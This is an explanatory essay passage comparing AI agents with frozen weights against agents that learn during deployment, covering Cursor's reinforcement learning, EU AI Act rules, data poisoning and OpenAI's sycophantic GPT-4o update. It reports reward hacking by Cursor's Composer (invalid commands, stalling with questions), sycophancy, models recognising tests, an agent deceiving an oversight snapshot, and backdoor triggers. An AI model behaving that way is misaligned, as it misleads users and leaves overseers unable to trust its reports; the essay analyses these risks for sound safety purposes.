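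One of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simple reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

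The model therefore does best to suggest code only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated but works on the same principle. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to dismiss far fewer.

Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data from it. It moved this quickly because of its training method, and changes in the world had little to do with it. The method estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own actions, so after each update the old data no longer match the model. Cursor has to release the new version to users to get on-policy data.

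In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards and update all the weights. They then run tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and release it if the results are good.

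Training on real users is attractive mainly because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but Cursor had already trained the product extensively in simulated environments.

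Fast cycles of this kind probably improve the agent's habits more than its knowledge. Users' reactions can teach it when to ask a question or how large an edit to make, but they contain much less information about new software libraries than the documentation does. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 starts from the same open-source checkpoint as Kimi K2.5. Much of its knowledge of the world may therefore be considerably older than its latest update.

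### How little time is left for testing

Testing has to fit into the same five hours as data collection, training and release. At that rate, Cursor could have released 28 versions of Composer in the six days that METR's investigators spent at OpenAI after the July incident.

A developer that spends a long time testing each version can still release often if it starts collecting data for the next version while it tests the current one. On-policy training makes this difficult because the next update needs data from users of the current version, who can't use it until testing ends. Every extra hour of testing then delays learning as well as the release.

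Cursor has found faults that arose from training Composer on live use. The training data originally left out cases where Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, so no single conversation would have looked wrong, but the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in simulated tests. This is plausible for faults that annoy users within an hour, but less so for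 a subtle security flaw that nobody discovers until months later.

Small declines can also add up even if every version passes its tests. Suppose each new version solves 0.1% fewer tasks than the one before. A test with 1,000 tasks can't detect such a small difference, because chance moves the score by more than a percentage point. After 100 versions, which takes three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the agent solves almost 10% fewer tasks. The developer can catch this by comparing each version with one from several weeks earlier as well as with its predecessor.

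The lag formula can estimate how many repairs are lost to longer testing. If the repair company retrains daily and adds a week of testing before each release, the share of time its agent is out of date rises from 0.8% to about 8%, and the company loses about 7,300 more repairs a year. On the two-month schedule, it loses only about 3,900 more from the same week of testing, because its agent is already out of date so often.

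## What freezing the weights does and does not make safer

The repair company loses thousands of repairs a year by testing for a week before each release. The seventh premise is that freezing the weights adds enough safety to justify such losses. The argument for it is that customers use the same model the developer tested, and that engineers can reproduce its faults, restore an earlier version, and screen data before training on them.

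### What a developer can do with fixed weights

Suppose the company wants to know how often its agent gives instructions that would flood a kitchen. If it runs 3,000 simulated requests and finds no such instruction, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 on requests like the simulated ones. Testing six releases a year this way takes 18,000 requests. If the weights changed every night, testing each version to the same standard would take more than a million requests a year.

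Freezing the weights makes a test result last longer, but it doesn't make the test better. A rate just under one in 1,000 still means nearly 1,000 floods in a million requests, and the test doesn't cover kinds of request that the simulation leaves out.

When a customer reports a flood, engineers can run the same frozen model on the same request. If the fault appears in only 1% of runs, 300 runs give them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they can then change one detail at a time to find the trigger. If the agent had kept learning since the accident, they would be examining a different model from the one that caused the flood. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that continued learning also makes it harder to assign blame, because the cause could be the original training, what the model learned later, or both.

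Freezing the weights makes it easier to choose which version to restore after a fault. With a few tested releases, the company has test results for each version it might go back to. A company could also save copies of an online agent every hour, but if a fault developed gradually over six months, there may be no clear point at which the agent was still sound.

Freezing the weights gives the developer more time to screen training data. An online agent's developer can screen data too, but a filter on a live stream has to accept or reject data almost immediately. With a frozen agent, a person can spend days between releases finding out why 1,000 similar repair reports arrived in one weekend.

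### How test results go out of date

The Oxford initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before deployment, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Even if no one attacks it, its test results could stop being accurate in three ways.

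CodeBot's capabilities may drift. If security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, it may become better at exploiting them. The original tests would then underestimate what it could do for a criminal.

CodeBot's refusals may erode if it learns from users' satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal, and 980 of them have a good reason for their request. Giving in would satisfy the 20 users with bad intentions as well as the other 980, so the feedback would teach CodeBot to give in and never to refuse those 20.

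CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests, for instance from formal wording or systematic probing, and behave more cautiously during them. Freezing only partly protects against this, because a model could learn to do this during training, before its release.

Testing the model continuously would help, but if it also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. The developer could avoid this by testing saved copies and then discarding them, but each result would apply to an earlier version of the live model.

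The initiative suggests several other safeguards for models that learn during use. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and require new tests if it drifts further. Developers could log what the model learns, or keep the parts that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, could help detect damage caused by updates. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and there are no mature tools yet for following a feature through further learning.

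Byrnes points out that an agent that keeps learning also invents its own concepts, which would be a problem even with better tools. He compares judging its thoughts to judging a chess game from a record of the connections in Magnus Carlsen's brain. The agent might keep all 50 features but learn to think about a request in a new way that never activates them.

### Does safety training survive further training?

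A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Further training can therefore weaken that tendency by accident, and has done so in experiments.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports tests on two language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. Attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless examples (school mathematics problems, sentences to classify as positive or negative, and computer code), and more often still when the training data included some harmful examples. The paper treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old, and adapts methods from continual learning to reduce it.

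*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the damage is a structural property of fine-tuning. It also points out that earlier methods for preventing forgetting aimed to preserve a model's skill at tasks, not its safety training.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, disagree that the damage is unavoidable. Their method estimates the safety risk throughout fine-tuning and uses the estimate to constrain the updates. The estimate can come from a safety judge or from a predictor that reads the model's activations before it starts to answer. In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method preserved safety on both harmless and malicious data, and the models still did well at the new tasks.

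All of these models are small compared with current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today. The experiments also used fine-tuning on prepared datasets, which is much closer to retraining between releases than to online learning, so they don't show that online learning is worse. Even a company that updates its agent only to teach it about new washing machines should therefore repeat its safety tests, so that it can find out before release whether the update has weakened the agent's refusals. If methods like that of Goel and colleagues work on larger models, they might also make online learning safer.

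### An agent that starts with good aims

Byrnes is concerned about whether goals will stay the same over time, which is harder to test than refusals. He imagines being sworn in as president of a country, determined to serve its people and never become corrupt. That day, he could try to control how he behaves years later by giving an honest accountant the passwords to his bank accounts and asking her to report anything suspicious, or by arranging to meet regularly with a sensible friend. These measures might help, but they don't guarantee that he'll still want to serve the people.

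An AGI could be in the same position. It may be trying in good faith to act ethically today, but over the next six months it will read new books and have new ideas and experiences. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to be sure it won't turn bad, though he doesn't claim that it will.

One possible safeguard is to keep a snapshot of the agent from before those six months and let it veto some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable and maybe even good, but he has two objections. The later version might trick or manipulate the snapshot. Or the later version might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back. (He describes his own younger self as a naive baby.)

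Suppose the latest repair agent has learned that running the pump in reverse is safe on a new type of machine. A snapshot from before that machine existed would veto the procedure. The company could test the procedure in the workshop and overturn the veto if it was mistaken. Deception is harder to handle, because an agent that knows more than its overseer can choose what evidence the overseer sees. A veto seems most useful for decisions that take little new knowledge to judge, such as whether the agent may change its own monitoring software.

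Freezing the weights prevents updates during use from changing the model's aims. The risk of such a change returns at each release, when the developer has to decide whether the new version still has the aims of the old one. The developer's tests help with this only if they can detect what has gone wrong.

### When an updated system is legally a new one

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

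CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change to a system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The law makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

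The law distinguishes mainly between planned and unplanned changes, and much less between learning and frozen systems. A system that learns every day within documented limits might not need a new assessment, while a frozen system might need one after a single unplanned update. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their plans broadly at the start, though CERRE notes that performance must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

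It is often unclear whether an update requires a new assessment. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest 12 months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It might lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist, which involves no training. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE thinks any of these changes could raise that question, and recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment.

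A general-purpose language model is harder to fit into this scheme because it has no initial assessment for a particular use to serve as a baseline for comparing updates. A company that turns such a model into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the legal duties.

The high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. Their details may also differ from the description above, because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 changed Article 43 and the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers the amending regulation.

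The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits developer-controlled retraining well, because the manufacturer can specify the tests each new version must pass.

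### Different behaviour from the same weights

One objection to the safety case is that an agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. The agent may accumulate notes, find new documents or receive new instructions.

The Oxford initiative replies that such changes are easier to undo. A developer can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, but if the agent has absorbed something harmful into its weights, the developer has to alter them without damaging anything else, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

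The ability to delete bad notes is an advantage, but deletion works only if the developer finds every copy of the bad advice. Suppose the repair agent writes a note that technicians can save time by leaving the water on, then uses it to write instructions for 20 types of machine. Deleting the original note leaves 20 sets of bad instructions. The company would need to keep dated copies of the agent's notes, as it does of the weights, and test the agent with months of notes in place instead of an empty memory.

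A frozen system can also become less safe because its inputs change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which may produce images in a different format from the training images.

CERRE describes a more complicated case in a hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The vendor of the first system updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, under a plan the vendor declared in advance.

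Suppose the old version rated 20% of patients high-risk and the new one rates 12%. Some patients who would have had sensitive alarms now have less sensitive ones, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Its earlier test results no longer reflect how it performs in this hospital. Even if each update is legal and well tested, somebody also has to test the systems together.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

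Retraining can introduce the faults that testing is supposed to catch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This can be dangerous for people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support or mental health advice.

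OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update in advance, and the model did not learn from users as it talked to them. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

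The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on standard test questions generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

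The user trial was a poor check because, like the training, it relied on user approval. If people give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, and it then scores well in a trial that counts them. A useful test needs a different source of information, such as experts who judge whether the advice was sound. OpenAI already had a written standard for this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

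Having an earlier version to restore helped once OpenAI recognised the problem, as it had by Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days was enough to expose a very large number of people.

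The system prompt may also have contributed to the fault. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence about the cause, because some of the differences could have come from OpenAI's emergency fix. Still, the fix shows how much the prompt can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

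OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the quantitative results are good. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that its tests won't catch everything and that some problems appear only in real use. It noticed sycophancy within days because the behaviour was conspicuous. A fault that affected one conversation in 100,000 might have lasted until the next release or longer.

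### Poisoned data and feedback loops

Data poisoning means planting misleading records so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Suppose a parts supplier wants the repair agent to recommend replacing the pump. The company's log has 100,000 requests, including 1,000 genuine pump replacements, of which 70% succeeded. The supplier submits 1,000 fake reports of successful replacements. Pump replacement now appears to succeed 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard procedure, although the fakes make up only about 1% of the log.

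An online agent might switch to pump replacements the same day. A developer who retrains between releases could notice the sudden cluster of reports, or try the procedure in the workshop and find that it still succeeds only 70% of the time. Some attacks are harder to detect. Poisoned data could teach the agent to misbehave only when a request contains a particular phrase, which tests without that phrase would miss. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate, whether or not they keep learning.

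Article 15 has a separate rule on feedback loops for systems that continue to learn. A feedback loop occurs when biased outputs affect the data the system later receives. For example, the repair agent might tell owners of one brand to buy a new machine instead of repairing the old one. The log then contains no repairs for that brand, so the agent never learns that most repairs would have worked.

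Freezing the weights slows this loop but doesn't stop it, because the next version is trained on a log with the same gap. Random trials or workshop repairs can fill this gap, as they can other gaps in coverage, but the developer has to notice it first. Until then, one group of customers bears most of the loss.

### When continued training is safer

A frozen model repeats its errors until somebody replaces it. Suppose the latest release floods a kitchen once in every 1,000 requests, and the agent handles 2,740 requests a day. If the fix comes with a new release 60 days later, the agent floods about 164 kitchens in the meantime. If the fix came the next day, it would flood about three. The company can shorten the wait by changing the agent's instructions or restoring an earlier version, but neither will help if the fault has been present in every version.

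In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano gives a more general reason to keep training. He considers situations where no handful of decisions matters much, and only the AI's average behaviour over a long period does. If the world changes and the AI starts making mistakes, the developer collects data on them and trains it further. The AI may behave badly for a while, but the total harm is small, so the developer can train on decisions as they arise without having to predict every difficult one in advance.

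Christiano expresses this as a target for the total loss compared with an AI that always does what people want. Over T decisions, the loss should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T,

leaving out constants. Here ρ is the most harm that a single decision can do, and k is the latency, or the number of decisions the AI makes before the developer can train it on the results of an earlier one.

Christiano measures the harm from each decision by assuming that the AI behaves ideally from the next decision onwards, so the total harm is the sum of the harm from individual decisions. If the developer could measure this harm perfectly, an established result about training algorithms would limit how fast the total grows. That result applies to convex problems, where the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training neural networks isn't a convex problem, so Christiano has no proof for them, but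 he thinks a similar limit is reasonable to expect and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

For the repair agent, ignoring floods, ρ is one failed repair. With a latency of 100 requests, the formula gives at most 100,000 extra failures over a million requests (10%), or a million over 100 million requests (1%). Daily retraining raises the latency to 2,740 requests. The limit over a million requests is then 2.7 million failures, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of requests. Actual losses would probably be far lower, so the formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting results.

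The limit on harm helps clarify when testing is worth the delay. Suppose testing increases the latency from one day's requests to eight days' worth. The limit improves only if the tests also cut the worst harm that one decision can do by more than a factor of eight. This is unlikely if the worst outcome is a machine that still won't drain, but much more plausible if the tests prevent the agent from giving advice that could start a fire.

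Christiano's argument allows the weights to stay frozen during use, because a developer can do the data collection and retraining he describes between releases. It also requires that AI systems can't corrupt their training process or take resources from people before retraining corrects them. Many safety researchers worry most about systems that could, but he deliberately sets that case aside to work on an easier problem first.

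Even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if people don't understand them. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards make every large change slow, but AI systems still make things worse through thousands of small steps that no human can follow. Frequent retraining would not help there, because the developer wouldn't know which steps to correct.

### Drift from one release to the next

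Retraining on what agents discover could also bring back the drift in aims that freezing is meant to prevent. If each version learns from the previous version's work, the tenth may have quite different aims from the first, even though no version's weights changed during use.

The developer can reduce this drift by starting each version from the same original model, as Amin and colleagues did with their robot policy, and repeating the safety training. But this doesn't remove drift that comes from the data. For example, the repair agents might discover that customers give higher ratings when the agent declares the machine fixed before anyone has tested it. The highly rated jobs in the log would then contain this trick, and any model trained to imitate them would learn it.

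Tests between releases may catch deception, but the result depends on how the developer responds. Byrnes warns that a developer can punish an AI only for the lies that get caught, and he expects this to produce a more skilful liar. A model may also behave well only while it believes it is being trained.

Repeated testing has a similar weakness even if the model never learns from the tests. Suppose every candidate version has the same hidden fault, and the test catches it 90% of the time. A developer who discards each failed candidate and tries another has an 88% chance of getting a faulty version past the test within 20 attempts. After a failed test, the developer should find out what caused the fault before training another candidate.

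### Fixed weights and tests protect against different things

The script retrains the repair agent every night, and the new version is released each morning without being tested. Engineers can reproduce Tuesday's flood with Tuesday's model and restore Monday's version if it worked better. But if the script trains on poisoned data or weakens the agent's refusals, customers will be using the damaged version the next morning.

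Suppose another agent learns continuously, but the company saves a copy every hour and runs a few-second automatic test on each update. The company can go back to an earlier copy and block some bad updates. However, it can't use any test that takes longer than a few seconds, such as a week of expert review or a month-long check that a repair worked.

Fixed weights protect customers mainly by giving the developer time. The results of a slow test can still apply to the model in use when they arrive, and engineers can investigate a fault without the model changing. Freezing does not itself protect against bad training data, forgotten safety training or changed aims, so the developer has to use that time to guard against them. If OpenAI had frozen the sycophantic GPT-4o for a month before release and run the same tests, it would probably still have released it.

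## Whether rivals that learn in deployment would win

A developer that tests each version for a month before release could fall behind a rival whose agents learn from every job as they do it. The size of the rival's lead would depend on what its agents learn that the developer can't collect from its own agents and teach to all of them later.

### Pooled experience

Eric Drexler objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, to imagining AI agents that each learn from their own experience, as people do. A thousand people studying arithmetic take as long as one, and each has to be taught, but a thousand agents can gather a given amount of experience a thousand times faster than one. The developer can train once and send the result to every agent as a software download, which divides the training cost per agent by a thousand. Drexler's example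 was Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and learning from the whole fleet. He argued that cars that learned only from their own trips could not compete on performance or safety.

Drexler expects developers to find routine errors by testing before release and to correct rare ones as they come up in use. If developers correct an error promptly, only the first agent to meet the new problem gets it wrong, so each of N agents has at most a 1/N chance of making that mistake.

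With frozen weights, the correction has to wait for a release. Suppose 1,000 repair agents all mishandle a certain fault, one mistake is enough to learn from, and a frozen fleet gets the correction 60 days after the first mistake. The total number of mistakes depends on how often each agent meets the fault:

| How the agents learn | Each meets the fault once a year | Each meets it once a week |
|---|---|---|
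| Alone, immediately | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pooled, after 60 days | 164 | 8,600 |
| Pooled, immediately | 1 | 1 |

The frozen fleet does better than agents that learn alone whenever the wait is shorter than the time between one agent's encounters with the fault. Fleet size doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both totals. Pooling with a delay therefore works well for rare faults and badly for common ones. Testing should catch most common faults before release, but not new ones, such as those that arise when a manufacturer has just changed a valve.

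A developer whose agents learn in deployment and pool their experience does best in this example, provided the first agent draws the right lesson from its mistake.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI on his website, goes further than Drexler in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, where he says he thinks agents that share experience may not need curiosity at all. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain, but a robot cat can start with the weights of a trained one and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. He lists possible substitutes for curiosity, including recordings of human behaviour, practice in simulation, simple random variation, and a large fleet that meets enough unusual cases by chance.

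If those aren't enough, he suggests having each copy commit to a single hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, after which the shared model learns from the outcome. This could find improvements that require several changes at once. If one copy in 1,000 acted on the hypothesis that three particular changes work together, a million jobs would include about 1,000 trials of that combination, compared with about one from the random variation in the earlier example. The developer can put the hypothesis in that copy's instructions, so the weights can stay fixed. But somebody has to think of the hypothesis first. A copy that sticks to a bad one could also flood many kitchens, so the developer should try this in the workshop.

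### Choosing what to learn from

Another of Gwern's essays, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is more favourable to the rival. Gwern argues that agents, which act, will be more intelligent as well as more useful than AIs that only answer questions, partly because agents can choose their own data. A model learns very little from most examples, because it already predicts them well.

Suppose the repair company wants to know the water pressure at which a hose comes loose, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it relies on records of jobs at random pressures, it needs about 1,000 of them. An agent that chooses its own tests can try the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that contains the answer, and so on. It needs only ten tests. For a permitted error ε, choosing the tests reduces the number of examples needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites this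 result for a toy problem. The result assumes that every test gives a clear answer, but real repairs often don't give one.

However, the developer can choose tests too. If it gets results in only three rounds, it can run nine evenly spaced tests in each. Each round narrows the remaining range to a tenth, so 27 tests are enough to narrow it to a thousandth of the original. Nearly all the saving comes from choosing the tests rather than from updating after each one.

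Gwern's example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also fits developer-controlled training. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. It explored positions that no human game contained, but only during training.

An agent that learns in deployment has an advantage when the developer doesn't know what to ask. If a pump makes an odd noise, an agent on the spot can investigate it, while a developer who reads the log a month later may find no mention of the noise. But a frozen agent can also investigate the noise and record the result for the next training run.

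Gwern acknowledges that agents which control more of their own learning are harder to build and can need much more computing power. They may not need less data overall, because the additional parts also have to learn. He still expects them to perform better in the end, and he expects the gap to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

### Skills that only one customer needs

Pooling is much less useful for knowledge that applies in only one workplace. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste. The models could pick up his preferences during a session, but lost them when it ended.

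Patel doubts that written notes can solve this. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to the next student, who still can't play. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. He was using models from the first half of 2025, and the software for managing long sessions has improved since then.

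In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel accepts that training a model once to use common tools such as web browsers is sensible, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel argues that nobody would build one training process for how a particular laboratory prepares its slides and then another for its next small task.

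The economics depend on how many customers need the same skill. If adding a skill costs the developer $50,000 and each customer gains $500 a year from it, the developer needs 100 customers to justify the cost within a year. For a skill that only one laboratory needs, an agent that learns on the job wins easily if it can learn from the laboratory's few examples.

Low-rank adaptation makes customer-specific training cheaper by adding small trainable layers to a model whose original weights stay frozen. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, each set of layers takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The technique works for small adjustments but not for large changes in skill. It also multiplies the testing. A developer that ran 3,000 simulated requests on each of 10,000 customers' adapted models would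 run 30 million in total.

Some knowledge may never reach the developer. A hospital, for example, might forbid the developer to train on patients' records. A rival's online agent could learn from those records inside the hospital, but its weights might then reveal something about the patients, so the hospital would have reason to forbid the rival to share the weights. The rival would have a better agent for that hospital, but not necessarily better agents elsewhere.

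### The case for a lifetime of experience

The best-known argument for agents that keep learning is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They argue that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas, and that AI developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. They propose that agents instead learn from "streams" of experience that last for years, with rewards based on real outcomes. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice.

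Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports learning from experience, but the experience came from software the developer could run itself. Silver and Sutton also define learning broadly enough to include adapting in context without changing the weights, so much of their programme is compatible with frozen deployment.

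They disagree with it about lifelong adaptation, warning that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world. They suggest that an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour distresses people and stop. They also admit that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene and that some safety risks will increase.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make a similar criticism, drawing on cognitive science. A child switches freely between watching, trying things and asking, while a deployed model learns "essentially nothing" and depends on human experts to collect data and retrain it. They argue that a larger training set can't fix this, because real life keeps producing cases that no dataset contains. They propose a controller that decides when the system should learn by observation and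 when by action. This is a research plan, not a working competitor. They acknowledge that learning by action often needs huge numbers of trials and clear rewards, which real settings rarely provide.

Other researchers think developers could update weights during use today but would gain little from it. Reinforcement learning on users' reactions already works in principle, but it is awkward to run continuously, and current models learn much less from each example than people do. Models are also poor at judging their own work, so an agent that learned from its own judgments might learn the wrong things. On this view, developers freeze their models because other improvements cost less. These researchers expect developers to make up for slow learning with large amounts of data and computing power, since one expensive training run can serve every copy.

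According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that simply making systems larger will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

### What developers do now

Transformer reported in early 2026 that developers freeze the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones) at deployment. If a user praises Claude, its weights don't change.

Later releases suggest that this practice continued. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same June knowledge cutoff as the previous version, so it evidently doesn't learn about new events as people use it. A cutoff doesn't rule out frequent small updates based on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its coding agent, but even that agent's weights stay fixed between releases.

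In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Patel expected the labs to release something they called continual learning that year, but thought models could take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

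Google has published two relevant designs. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning divides a model into layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can take in new information while slow ones preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a test model built on Nested Learning, beat standard designs of a similar type on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. Google's tests did not show whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings.

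Investors seem willing to fund the alternative to frozen deployment. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, says that David Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company with reported initial funding of about one billion dollars.

Frozen models have improved very quickly. The best score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 80% between March and November 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and language models have changed how programmers work. Patel applies a stricter standard, arguing that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for models that could replace employees, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. AI companies' revenue is still a tiny fraction of that.

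Frozen models have had no serious online competitor, so this evidence doesn't show that freezing works better than online learning. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, while outside estimates put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at around a trillion. The absence of a large online learner is some evidence that the method doesn't work well yet, since companies would have a strong incentive to build one if it were profitable. But it could also reflect years of investment in tools for training fixed models, in which case one good solution to forgetting might quickly make online learners competitive.

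A fair comparison would put two copies of the same strong model in the same job for several months and give each the same amount of compute. One would keep notes and receive periodic retraining, while the other would update its weights as it worked.

### Which arrangement suits which task

A frozen model has the advantage when many users share a stable task, such as working with spreadsheets or repairing a common washing machine. The developer can pool millions of examples, train once and rely on the test results for a long time. An online rival would learn a little sooner, but in the bandit problems a few well-timed releases captured most of the benefit of constant updating. Once both had learned the task, they would mostly get cases they already handled well. Patel doubts that the millionth copy of an AI consultant would learn much that the other 999,999 had not.

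On a fast-changing task, whether a rival that learns in deployment would win depends on how the change is discovered. Silver and Sutton's examples of changes that could defeat a fixed system differ in this respect. Scientists publish new discoveries, so a frozen agent can look them up. If hardware breaks, the agent may detect the problem and work around it within the same job. But if a pandemic suddenly changes what customers want, the first sign may be that familiar advice stops working, before anybody has written about the change.

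An online learner has the advantage in that last case if results come back quickly and the frozen agent's average retraining lag is long (more than about 16 days in the repair example). A developer who expects such changes could keep the main model frozen and retrain only a small part of the system every hour, but would have to test that part quickly.

Long work on a problem that is new to everyone is the hardest case for freezing. Suppose an agent spends two years trying to invent a new battery material. No other copy has relevant experience to share, there is nothing to look up, and each idea builds on earlier ones. If Byrnes is right that continual learning is essential for this kind of work, a frozen agent would eventually get stuck and need its developer to retrain it.

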